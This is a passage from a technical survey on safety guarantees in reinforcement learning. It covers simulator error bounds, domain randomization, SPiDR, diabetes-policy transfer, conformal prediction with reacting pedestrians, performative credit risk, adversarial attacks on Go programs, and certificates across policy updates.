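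Training tends to widen this gap. As a policy learns to avoid danger, it collects less data from dangerous states. The algorithm also searches for the highest reward within the cost limit, which favours policies whose cost the simulator underestimates. Han and Feng (2026) mention in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* that recorded real-world data can also contain too few edge cases, which can make estimates of the tails of the reward and cost distributions inaccurate. Such errors affect CVaR directly because it is calculated entirely from one of these tails.

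Simulators are also less reliable in some states than in others. For a cart that must swing up a pole and balance it, *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared the next states that simulators with different physical parameters predicted from the same state and action. The predictions differed most when the pole was nearly upright, where a slight push decides which way it falls, and they generally differed more for stronger actions.

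The same paper bounds the effect of such errors on expected cost:

real cost ≤ simulated cost + W × γL/(1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. W is the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated next states, averaged over the states that the policy visits in simulation. L bounds how much the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. With γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99. If moving the robot by one centimetre changes its expected future cost by at most 5 (L = 5), an average error of 0.01 centimetres per step can add 4.95 to the expected cost, about half of a cost limit of 10. But L must hold in the real environment, and it is very large near the shelf.

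### Simulated patients with diabetes

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026, International Conference on Machine Learning) measures how well safe policies transfer from one patient to others. The simulator covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 with and without one. The agent sees glucose readings, the insulin still active in the body and recent meals, but not the patient's insulin sensitivity or absorption rate. It recommends insulin doses and meals, which the simulated patient may not accept.

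All eight algorithms in the study limit expected cumulative cost during training. Kwon and colleagues describe this cost in their conference slides as penalizing clinical risk, threshold violations and dangerous glucose trends. Each algorithm produced nine policies, one for each combination of diabetes type and age group (child, adolescent or adult). Each policy trained on a single patient in one-day runs and was then tested, without further training, on the nine other patients in its cohort for seven simulated days.

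The outcomes are standard clinical measures. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index is the average of a risk score computed from each reading. Readings of 70 and 180 both score about 7.7. The score rises faster below this range than above it because a small drop in glucose is as dangerous as a larger rise, so readings of 54 and 230 both score about 18.

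| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient (%) | Time in range, unseen patients (%) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
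| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80 percent and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. Seven algorithms met both on the training patient, but none met either on the unseen patients. The seven algorithms' time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, which for CPO (constrained policy optimization) means about two and a half more hours outside the range each day. PCPO, a variant that projects each policy update back towards the permitted region, performed poorly throughout, so its slight improvement on unseen patients is not evidence of robustness.

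The study is entirely simulated, and the algorithms limited a cost that correlates with the clinical measures but differs from them. Training on a single patient is also a hard test, which the researchers chose because data on individual patients are scarce. A policy trained on many patients might have lost less.

### What the shield recovered

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a component that checks the policy's actions during use. It pairs the policy's most probable insulin doses with every meal option and forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair. The forecasting model combines several learned patterns of glucose change and weights them using the patient's recent data, so it can adapt to someone new. If the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield makes the action less likely. When measured glucose is below 60, it blocks insulin and requires carbohydrates,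 whatever the forecast. Between 60 and 80, it leaves the choice to the policy, because forecasts in that range led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.

The shield improved time in range in 22 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type. The largest gains were for type 2 patients with a pump, whose time in range rose by 14.2 percentage points with PPO-Lag and by 13.5 points, to 95.1 percent, with CPO. Only 2 combinations had both a time in range above 80 percent and a risk index below 5 without the shield, compared with 14 when it was used.

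The forecasting shield helped least when the underlying policy was bad, because it can only choose among the doses that the policy favours. Even with the shield, PCPO's time in range was only 35 to 45 percent. A simpler shield with fixed rules sometimes did better for PCPO and CUP. For most other policies, the simpler shield often did more harm than good, because a large insulin dose pushed glucose too low, the rules then triggered a meal, and glucose swung back up. With the forecasting shield, three algorithms gained 0.7 to 4.5 percentage points of time in range among type 2 patients without a pump, but the patients' glucose also became more variable.

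The shield has its own guarantee. If the forecast overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL with probability at most α, an action the shield permits keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dL over the forecast period with probability at least 1 − α. The bound on forecast error must hold for the new patient, so it is another assumption about Q. The average forecast error was only 2.8 mg/dL over two hours, but the training and test data came from the same simulator. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate the forecasts.

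### Implications for CVaR

These results concern policies with a limit on expected cost. A CVaR limit at the same level is stricter, so a policy that met it would have started with a larger margin. But a CVaR estimated from one patient covers only reweightings of that patient's days, and a patient with higher insulin sensitivity may have glucose levels that the training patient never reaches. A CVaR certificate from a single patient could therefore plausibly fail too, but the study does not measure how often or by how much.

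Older experiments suggest that training against CVaR makes policies more robust. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to walk, run, hop and swim while limiting how low the average of their worst returns (total rewards per run) could fall. They then changed the robots' mass. Every algorithm lost reward as the mass moved away from its training value, but the CVaR method did better than its competitors in several tasks, most clearly with the hopper and the swimmer. Part of that lead existed even at normal mass, where the hopper's average return was 3,145 with the constraint and 2,726 with the same basic algorithm without it.

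This is evidence from tests, and the accompanying theory does not turn it into a guarantee. Ying and colleagues prove that the change in expected return is at most

2γ/(1 − γ) × (largest total variation distance at any step) × (gap in value between the best and worst states).

With γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.001, the return can change by up to 19.8 percent of that gap. A policy with a smaller gap is less exposed, but the value of the worst state is hard to estimate, so the algorithm limits the CVaR of returns instead. Limiting that CVaR does not bound the gap, so the theorem gives no certificate for the trained policy. The algorithm also resets the CVaR threshold from recent returns during training, which leaves no fixed limit to certify. And the constraint applies to reward, not to a separate safety cost.

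### Domain randomization

Domain randomization trains a policy in many simulators instead of one. The developer chooses a range for each uncertain quantity, such as mass, friction or motor strength, draws simulators at random from these ranges, and keeps the average cost across them within the limit. The method is easy to run in parallel and has become the usual way to prepare a policy for the real world.

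A guarantee on a policy's average cost across the simulators a developer chose does not limit its cost in each one. If a policy has an expected cost of 5 on each of nine simulated floors and 50 on a tenth, the average is 9.5, which meets a limit of 10. On a real floor like the tenth, its expected cost would be about five times the limit.

Adding simulators doesn't help if they all share an error. As and colleagues construct an example with two actions, either of which may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost. Every simulator gives a probability of 0.55 for reaching this state after the first action and 0.50 after the second, while the true probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55. If the cost limit allows a probability of at most 0.55, training selects the first action, which breaks the limit in reality. Only the second action is safe, and no weighting of the simulators would make the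 algorithm choose it.

The same problem appeared in their simulated race car. The training simulators left out the forces between tyres and ground, which the test simulator included. Widening the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make the policy safe, because no throttle setting could reproduce those forces.

Domain randomization trains a policy under varied simulated physics, and its benefit depends heavily on whether the developer varies the parameters that change in deployment. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods on five simulated control tasks with altered physics. Policies from standard safe reinforcement learning met the safety limit in 51 percent of cases. Domain randomization raised this to 76 percent when it varied the same parameter as the tests, but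 only to 55 percent when it varied a different one. With the right parameter, it also earned 14 percent more reward than standard safe learning in the altered environments, so robustness doesn't always reduce performance.

### Tests on a race car and a walking robot

SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, keeps the random simulators and adds a penalty where they disagree. At each step of a simulated run, a group of simulators with different parameters predicts the next state from the current state and action. The algorithm adds up the variances of the predicted quantities (positions, speeds and so on) to get a number v, and it trains the policy on the cost

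c + λv,

where c is the ordinary cost of the step and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy thus learns to avoid states where the simulators make conflicting predictions, even if none of them predicts harm. In three simulated tasks, groups of eight or more simulators kept the cost within its limit, and the extra computation was small.

The expected cost in the real environment stays within the limit if the penalty at every state is at least the simulator's worst error there multiplied by γL/(1 − γ), the factor from the earlier bound. The developer can't measure that error in simulation and has to use λv instead, which is reasonable if the real dynamics are close to those of the simulators as a group. The error bound that As and colleagues derive has a separate term for the distance between the real dynamics and this group, which v doesn't measure. Simulators that all make the same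 wrong prediction can therefore make a dangerous state look safe.

Researchers tested SPiDR on two physical machines. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without leaving its arena or hitting obstacles, and harder collisions added more to its safety cost. A four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, had to follow speed commands while keeping its joints out of the outer quarter of their range, and every step with a joint in that zone added 1 to its cost. The researchers trained all policies only in simulation, then ran five trials with the car and ten with the robot. Policies trained with domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines, whereas those trained with SPiDR stayed within it on both.

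The added caution hardly reduced performance in these trials. The Go1 followed commands about as well under either method, and the car did better with SPiDR because the faster policies from domain randomization often overshot the goal. Simply lowering the cost limit in simulation, even to zero, did not keep the real car within the original limit, partly because the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the stricter one.

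The choice of λ weakens the claim that SPiDR needs no real-world data. As and colleagues advise starting on the real machine with the largest plausible value, then lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. A large enough initial value can make the first trial safe, but choosing it requires prior knowledge of the simulator's accuracy, and finding the final value requires real trials. The guarantee also covers only expected cost, and a few trials give little information about rare failures. After ten trials without a fall, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability of a fall is still 26 percent.

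SPiDR gave up more reward in a separate simulated comparison by Han and Feng. One task was to navigate around hazards with a cost limit of 10, and every method's average cost was below that limit in training. The table gives the results in new environments, many outside the training range.

| Method | Cost in new environments | Reward in new environments |
|---|---|---|
| Training in one simulator | 29.6 | 91.4 |
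| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83.2 |
| Training against disturbed observations | 24.1 | 12.9 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 |
| Han and Feng's method | 8.9 | 49.6 |

Here domain randomization made the policy less safe than training in a single simulator did. SPiDR came close to the limit but earned about half as much reward as domain randomization, and its agent sometimes stopped moving to avoid costs. In a second task, driving a car in traffic with a cost limit of 20, SPiDR's cost was 18.5 and domain randomization's was 21.6.

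Han and Feng's own method uses early experience in the new environment to infer what kind of environment it is. At first it judges actions by the CVaR of their predicted cost, which measures the upper tail, and it becomes less cautious as the inference improves. CVaR is a temporary safety margin here, because the guarantee is for expected cost. The guarantee also assumes that the real environment falls within the distribution of training simulators.

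### Robust constrained learning

Robust constrained learning replaces the average over environments with a worst case over an ambiguity set. Most versions must search for the worst environment throughout training, which is difficult and can lead to very cautious policies. Queeney and Benosman avoid this search by generating five variants of each recorded step in a single training environment, stretching or shrinking the change in state by up to 20 percent in each dimension. Their algorithm then sorts the variants by predicted cost and takes a weighted average. In their main experiments, the variant with the highest predicted cost receives about 46 percent of the weight, and the others receive about 23, 15, 10 and 6 percent.

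They prove that weighting the variants this way is equivalent to requiring the limit to hold under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. That set contains reweightings of the developer's original distribution of environments, with a separate worst case for each state and action. CVaR would also be a valid choice of weights. Used this way, it would average over the worst environments, whereas the CVaR of a trajectory's cost averages over the worst random outcomes within one environment. A developer can therefore keep the CVaR of a trajectory's cost low without having considered any other environment.

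Queeney and Benosman acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the distribution of variants and the weights, both of which the developer chooses. In their tests, the method met the safety limit in 80 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for standard safe learning, and roughly halved the average cost. It earned 8 percent more reward than standard safe learning in the altered environments, less than the 14 percent gain from well-chosen domain randomization.

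The method did much worse on the physical Go1. When As and colleagues ran it with its default settings, the robot followed its commands in only 12 percent of trials and fell in the rest. They suspect the main cause was training in a single simulator without domain randomization, and note that developers could combine the two methods.

### Certificates over sampled environments

A developer may also want to know how likely a new environment is to break the limit. A scenario certificate bounds this probability by treating whole environments as the sample. The developer freezes the policy, draws N fresh environments and records the policy's performance in each. A new environment from the same distribution is then unlikely to be worse than the worst of the N. If the developer can measure performance exactly, the calculation is the same as for counting failures, and 300 environments give 99 percent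 confidence that at most 1.5 percent of all environments are worse than the worst one in the sample.

In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) extend this method to environments that the developer knows only from recorded runs. They estimate confidence intervals for each environment's transition probabilities and compute the policy's worst performance within those intervals. The added uncertainty raises the bound for 300 environments from 1.5 to 2.7 percent.

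One example is a simulated drone that must reach a target without hitting obstacles in varying weather. The certificate guarantees, with 99 percent confidence, a success probability of at least 0.71 in all but 2.7 percent of weather conditions. The measured success probability fell below 0.71 in only 0.3 percent of conditions. The certificate therefore allows the drone to fail up to 29 percent of the time in the conditions it covers, and more often in the rare conditions it doesn't.

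The developer may be able to guarantee a higher success rate by ignoring the worst sampled environments, but the guarantee can then exclude more environments. The excluded share can reach 5.2 percent if the five worst are ignored and 7.5 percent if the ten worst are. The certificate does not change the policy, so any loss of performance comes from the training method. A robust drone policy, for example, may take a long detour around the obstacles even on calm days, when a shorter route would be safe.

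All these figures apply to new environments drawn from the same distribution as the sample. Test flights on 300 randomly chosen days can support a bound for other days of the same kind. If the developer instead draws 300 wind settings in a simulator, the bound covers only the simulator's wind distribution.

Strict limits require tests in many environments, just as they require many failure-free trials. A limit of one in 1,000 at 99 percent confidence requires 4,603 environments, even if the developer knows exactly how the policy performs in each. Longer tests in the same environments don't reduce that number. A diabetes policy that met its limit on nine randomly chosen patients could still exceed it for up to 28 percent of all patients, at 95 percent confidence, however many days of data each of the nine supplied.

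## Other agents that react or attack

People, other vehicles and opposing players may choose their actions in response to the agent's policy, whereas a floor's friction is the same however a robot brakes. The trajectory distribution then depends on both the rule they follow and the agent's policy, so the probability of a violation is undefined until both are specified.

Pedestrians who never notice a car walk the same paths whatever it does, so a developer can record those paths once and use them to test any driving plan. When pedestrians react to the car, their paths depend on the plan. Each plan still has a definite violation rate as long as pedestrians keep responding the same way, but the developer can't get that rate from recordings made under a different plan. An attacker studies the car's policy first and then decides how to act to make it fail. The developer can measure the failure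 rate against one particular attacker, but the rate may be different for another attacker.

Suppose that a cautious car, whose software stays the same, has a near miss with one in 1,000 pedestrians who keep their distance. If local people learn that it always yields and start stepping out in front of it, the rate may rise to one in 50. If a person waits until the car can no longer stop and then steps out, the rate is close to 100%.

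### A car and a pedestrian

Split conformal prediction puts a tube around a pedestrian's forecast path and lets the car plan a route outside it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show that setting the tube's radius becomes circular when the pedestrian reacts to the car. The radius determines the car's plan, the plan influences the pedestrian's path, and the developer needs that path to set the radius. If the developer calibrates while the car drives slowly and keeps well clear, the radius may come out small. The car will then drive faster and closer, and pedestrians will step further aside than they did during calibration.

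The proposed remedy is to add a margin for the change of plan. The car drives in episodes, and within an episode it repeats one fixed plan, a list of speed commands with one for each time step. From these runs the developer computes q, the radius that was sufficient under that plan. Suppose that when no command changes by more than 1 metre per second, a pedestrian with the same intentions is never more than S metres from where they would have been. The distance between the forecast and the real path then changes by at most S times the largest change in any command. So the radius

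q + S × (change of plan)

contains at least as large a share of the paths under the new plan as q did under the old one.

The developer doesn't yet know the new plan, because it depends on the new radius. Let r be the old radius, r′ the new one, and A the most that any command can change per metre of radius. With κ = S × A, the margin is at most κ|r′ − r|, so it is enough that

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

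If κ is below 1, the smallest radius that meets this condition is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) when q ≤ r, and
r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) when q > r.

Suppose the car starts with a radius of 2 metres, the runs show that 1 metre would have been enough, and S and A are both 0.5, so κ = 0.25. The new radius is (1 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.2 metres. This is 0.8 metres smaller, so no command changes by more than 0.4 metres per second and no pedestrian's path shifts by more than 0.2 metres, the margin added to q.

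Each update is safe with confidence 1 − δ, provided that the first radius was safe and that S and A are correct. This does not guarantee that the radius will settle. Ideally it approaches a value r* for which the car's plan produces exactly the pedestrian behaviour that r* allows for. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the radius needed changes by at most κ metres for each metre of change in the radius used in planning. Without sampling error, an update that shrinks the radius then multiplies its distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is always below 1. An update that expands the radius can multiply that distance by 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only if κ < 1/3. At κ = 0.25 the worst factor is two thirds, but at κ = 0.6 it is 3, and the proof of convergence no longer applies. A sampling error in every episode leaves the radius off by up to 1/(1 − 3κ) times that error, or four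 times at κ = 0.25.

### Tests with a pedestrian and with quadcopters

In the simulated test, a car had five seconds to reach a goal while staying at least 0.8 units from a pedestrian. The pedestrian walked at a steady speed and also moved directly away from the car, faster as the car got closer. The forecast deliberately left out this reaction. The target was for 90 percent of paths to stay inside the tube, with a confidence error of 0.05 and 1,000 runs per episode, so q was the 939th smallest score.

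With the margin, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78, the car's performance improved, and coverage of the pedestrian's path met the target throughout. Under a rule that recalibrated after every episode but left out the margin, coverage fell to near zero in the early episodes and recovered only when the radius stopped changing, because successive plans were then almost the same. Two rules that calibrated only once ended with a radius of about 0.54 and also lost nearly all coverage.

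Coverage fell steeply partly because the simulated pedestrian was very predictable. Random noise shifted the final position by only about 0.11 in each direction (one standard deviation), so most runs had similar scores, and a slightly larger reaction pushed almost all of the paths out of the tube at once. Real people would vary more, so coverage would probably decline more gradually. The figure shows that the certificate's statement about paths was false, but it doesn't imply collisions, because this pedestrian always moved away from the car.

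The failure in the early episodes matters for methods that rely on repeated recalibration alone. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) call the problem endogenous distribution shift, and recalibrate until the interaction between the agents stops changing. They prove that this process converges if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how much the calibrated margin changes with the trajectory distribution, and the second is how much the distribution changes with the margin. In simulations with two and three agents, their method raised success rates by up to 9.6 percent over other conformal methods. But the safety guarantee they aim for applies to the distribution at the end of this process, and the agent has to drive among the others to reach that distribution.

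Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also tested a quadcopter flying among five others towards a goal. They used 200 runs per episode for calibration and another 100 to measure results. With the margin, the radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one update and to about 1 metre after five, and the reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. Here κ was 0.6, too high for the convergence proof to apply. The radius still settled, probably because most updates shrank it, and at κ = 0.6 a shrinking update moves it at least a quarter of the way to r*.

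No collisions occurred under any rule in this test, including the rules that ignored the reaction. The researchers attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to fly in a group where every member tried to avoid collisions. They kept clear of the test vehicle whatever margin it used, and its changes of plan hardly affected them. The test therefore provides little evidence about the margin's value for safety, and none about flying among pilots who don't give way.

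### Credit applicants and CVaR

Reactions also affect limits on the average of the worst outcomes. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a lender that automatically approves applications if a model's predicted probability of default is low enough and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Applicants who know roughly where the cut-off is can make themselves look safer without becoming safer, so loosening the rule changes who qualifies as well as how many. Predictions are called performative when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict.

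The lender starts with a threshold so strict that it approves nobody automatically, then relaxes it in rounds. In each round it collects n cases under the current threshold and moves to the lowest threshold for which

measured risk + sampling margin + τ × (reduction in threshold) ≤ limit.

The last term on the left guards against the applicants' reaction. Let γ be the most that the distribution of losses can shift, in Wasserstein distance, per unit change in the threshold. (In the previous section γ was a discount factor.) For a limit on the average loss, τ must be at least γ. For CVaR, the earlier bound for Wasserstein shifts, ρ/β, applies. Li and colleagues limit the average of the worst 10 percent of losses, which they call 90%-CVaR, so τ must be at least

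γ/(1 − 0.9) = 10γ.

Their test used real credit records, in which 6.4 percent of borrowers had serious payment trouble, and assigned each such case a simulated cost between 0 and 1. They calculated that γ was at most 0.205, so τ had to be at least 2.05. The CVaR limit was 0.25, and approving everyone would have given a CVaR of about 0.32. Lowering the threshold by 0.05 in one round therefore used up about 0.10 of the 0.25 before any allowance for sampling error. If the CVaR covered the worst 1 percent instead of the worst 10 percent, the same step would need a guard of 1.03, more than the largest possible cost.

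CVaR also required 10,000 cases per round, compared with 2,000 in a separate test that limited the average loss, because most applicants cost the lender nothing and so provide little information about the tail. By the paper's formula for sampling error, the procedure could not have left its starting threshold with only 2,000 cases. With 10,000, the simulated runs ended with a CVaR between 0.13 and 0.25, as intended.

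### Where the sensitivity comes from

Instead of the distribution under the next policy, these guarantees require knowing how strongly the other agents react. Li and colleagues say that γ is typically unknown and suggest using knowledge of the field to choose a high enough τ. A real lender would not know the rule applicants follow, but Li and colleagues wrote that rule for their experiment, so they could calculate γ. Any applicant who could qualify by lowering their predicted default probability by 0.3 did so, which makes γ at most the share of defaulters (0.064) times the highest density of their scores (3.2).

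Calculating S from known physical limits tends to give a value too large to use. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for this, but note that its result grows exponentially with the number of time steps. For their own simulated pedestrian, it gives an S of about 190, even if the car always keeps its distance of 0.8. With that S, changing the car's speed by 0.1 could move the pedestrian by 19 units. But the simulated reaction never exceeds 1 unit per second, so over five seconds two different plans can't put the pedestrian more than 10 units apart.

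They suggest estimating the sensitivities from data instead. The developer tries a range of radii, compares the resulting plans and paths, and uses the steepest observed change as the estimate. Under some assumptions about how densely the trials cover the range, this estimate has its own confidence error, which the developer must add to δ. In a simulator, the developer can easily replay the same pedestrian, with the same random numbers, under two different plans. But on a street each person crosses once, so the developer can compare only groups of people.

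A lender could likewise vary its threshold slightly at random and watch how applicants respond. This could reveal that an assumed γ was too low but not confirm that it was high enough, because applicants may respond more strongly at untried thresholds or as they learn the rule.

Some reactions have no useful sensitivity. A pedestrian at the kerb decides whether to cross or wait, and a small change in the car's speed may reverse the decision. The two paths differ by the width of the road, however small the change in speed.

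*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams of robots and explicitly requires a valid bound on the sensitivity before each update. If no new margin satisfies the safety condition, the team returns to its original, conservative margin, which the method assumes is safe in every round. The guarantee can allow some robots to fail, for example by requiring that at least four of five keep track of a target. Because robots on the same mission influence each other, each mission counts as one data point, however many robots take part. A guarantee at the 90 percent level with a confidence error of 0.05 requires at least 29 missions.

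### Adversarial opponents in Go

A bound on sensitivity doesn't help against an opponent who searches for the policy's mistakes, because the opponent looks for situations in which a small change has a large effect. The clearest experiments use the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group by occupying every free point next to it. Go programs have played far better than any human for years, and an attacker can influence them only through legal moves.

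*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The researchers trained an adversary program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network but had no access to its weights. It learned to make KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then fail to detect that the group was in danger. The adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against a version that used 4,096 steps of search per move, far more than KataGo needs for superhuman play. Yet amateurs easily beat the adversary, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out.

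KataGo's developer then added positions from this attack to the training games. A new version from May 2023, using 600 steps of search per move, won all 400 test games against the original adversary. From this result, a developer could have concluded with 95 percent confidence that this adversary would win fewer than 0.75 percent of further games. That conclusion was valid for the adversary tested, but the researchers then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of its games against a May 2023 version that used 4,096 steps per move.

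In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more thorough defences would hold. One was KataGo's ongoing training on positions from known attacks. Another was nine rounds of training in which the program learned to beat the latest adversary, and a new adversary then learned to beat the program. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

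| Defended program | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |

In the arms race, the program quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against each adversary it trained on, and the final version beat all the earlier ones. It therefore had an excellent record against known attacks. The adversary that won 81 percent of games against it used less than 5 percent as much training compute as the program, and the one that won 42 percent used 26 percent as much. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A human player would see only slight differences between them and could defend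 against each just as easily, but the program didn't apply what it had learned from one variation to the next.

The 91 percent result came from a different attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones and the rule against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing. Tseng and colleagues also switched to a different type of neural network, and the ring attack still worked.

More search made the programs harder to beat, and training against attacks made new attacks less reliable than the original one. The attackers could also query a frozen copy of the program as often as they liked, which an ordinary opponent can't do. But a human expert could reproduce the attacks by hand once they were known, so a later attacker doesn't need the same access.

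The results also show why a CVaR limit measured against ordinary opponents gives so little protection here. Suppose an attack requires ten odd moves, each of which an ordinary player would make 1 percent of the time. The full sequence has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ in ordinary play, but an adversary plays it every time. This is a 10²⁰-fold increase in probability, while CVaR at β = 0.05 allows for only a 20-fold increase.

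### Worst-case guarantees and their cost

The alternative is to require that the violation probability stay below ε for every opponent in a stated set:

the largest P(C > ℓ) over all opponents in the set ≤ ε.

This statement has a definite meaning even if nobody knows which opponent will appear. But the policy must be ready for the most harmful behaviour in the set even when everyone around it is harmless. Suppose a car is passing a pedestrian who is standing 2 metres from its path and could run at 4 metres per second. In the worst case, the pedestrian is in front of the car half a second later. Even with no delay before braking, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 4 metres per second (about 14 kilometres per hour) or less. It would have to slow to that speed for every person near the kerb. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues reject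 this kind of guarantee as overly conservative.

Proving a worst-case guarantee also takes a lot of computation. In Go, a proof is a solution tree, which contains a winning answer to every possible reply. If the opponent has 100 possible moves at each turn, a tree that covers ten turns has 10²⁰ branches. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems for which programs have found such proofs, each concerning only whether one group of stones can survive. The solvers keep the tree manageable by identifying the part of the board that matters and ignoring moves elsewhere. No comparable proof exists for a whole game by KataGo.

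Searching for attacks is easier than proving that none exists, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate, while a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. An adversary that wins 42 percent of games shows that the worst case is at least that bad. If a search finds nothing, a better search might still succeed. Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure robustness by the amount of compute an attacker needs. A developer can report that no attack succeeded within a given compute budget. This is useful evidence, but it covers only the methods that the testers tried.

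If attackers are rare, the developer can include their frequency in the bound. Suppose at most a fraction *a* of encounters involve an attacker and the certificate holds for the rest. Even if every attack succeeds, the overall violation rate is at most ε + *a*. As with the total variation bound, testing doesn't reduce the added term. *a* may also grow once an attack is known to work. After the ring attack became public, online players found more variations themselves.

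An intermediate approach adjusts the set of possible behaviours to what the agent observes. *Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Sung, Kim and Hovakimyan, 2024) describes a method that continually estimates how far another vehicle's control inputs differ from a behaviour model's predictions. A larger gap enlarges the ambiguity set around the forecast, and the planner must meet a CVaR limit for every distribution in that set. The car can then drive normally near predictable vehicles and give erratic ones more room. The method reduced the collision rate in simulated traffic. But the size of the set depends on behaviour observed so far, so a driver who follows the model closely until the moment of attack keeps the estimated gap small, and the planner will have left little room when the attack begins.

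## The agent's own later updates

Developers usually update a policy after release by retraining it on new data, correcting faults or tuning it to earn more reward. Some systems also keep learning without anyone's involvement. Each update changes how the agent acts and therefore which states it reaches, so P changes even if the environment stays the same.

### Why a certificate belongs to one policy

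Suppose a warehouse robot uses a level aisle except in one run in 1,000, when it takes a ramp, and tips over on one ramp run in ten. Its failure rate is 0.0001, well within a limit of 0.001. An update then teaches it that the ramp is quicker, and it takes the ramp in half of its runs, which raises its failure rate to 0.05. The 2,995 failure-free trials used to certify the old policy probably included only about three ramp runs.

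A certificate can mislead an engineer who uses it to design the next policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives an example in which a position x must never fall below zero. The engineer's model predicts that a positive control input raises x, but in reality it lowers x. The test policy applies a constant input of −0.3, which raises x, so every test run is safe. The engineer calculates from these runs that the model's error stays below 1.34 in 90 percent of cases.

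The engineer now builds a controller with 1.34 as its safety margin. It applies a positive input strong enough, according to the model, to keep x above zero even with an error of that size. The input instead pushes x down, and every run leaves the safe region within 0.75 time units. The bound of 1.34 was correct only for the policy that produced the data, because the model's error grows with the strength of the input and is at least 2.5 in each of these runs.

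As with the car and the pedestrian, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose adding a margin to account for the change of controller. This margin again requires a bound on sensitivity.

### False passes over many updates

Testing each update separately creates another problem. Suppose a developer tests 100 unsafe updates independently, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

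1 − 0.95^100 = 0.994.

A team that releases weekly reaches 100 updates in less than two years. If only ten of the 100 are unsafe, the chance is still 40 percent. The developer doesn't know how many are unsafe, so a guarantee for the whole series has to hold even if all of them are.

### Estimating a new policy's cost from old runs

A developer could test each update by running it, but this would put an uncertified policy into use. Importance weighting estimates the new policy's cost from runs of the old one. If w is the probability of a trajectory under the new policy divided by its probability under the old policy, then

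E_new[C] = Σ P_new × C = Σ P_old × (P_new/P_old) × C = E_old[wC],

where the sums run over all trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and w is simply the product over all steps of

(new policy's probability of the action)/(old policy's probability of the action).

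The developer can therefore calculate w from the two policies without a model of the environment. For the warehouse robot, a ramp run has a weight of 0.5/0.001 = 500, and the weighted failure rate is 0.0001 × 500 = 0.05, which is correct. But 2,995 runs of the old policy have a 74 percent chance of containing no failures, in which case the estimate is zero. A valid test must add a wide margin for failures that are rare in the data and have large weights.

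Weights also become more extreme as trajectories get longer. Suppose that at every step the old policy chooses each of two actions with probability 0.5, while the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.1 or 0.9.

| Steps | Weight if both actions occur equally often | Largest possible weight | Mean squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
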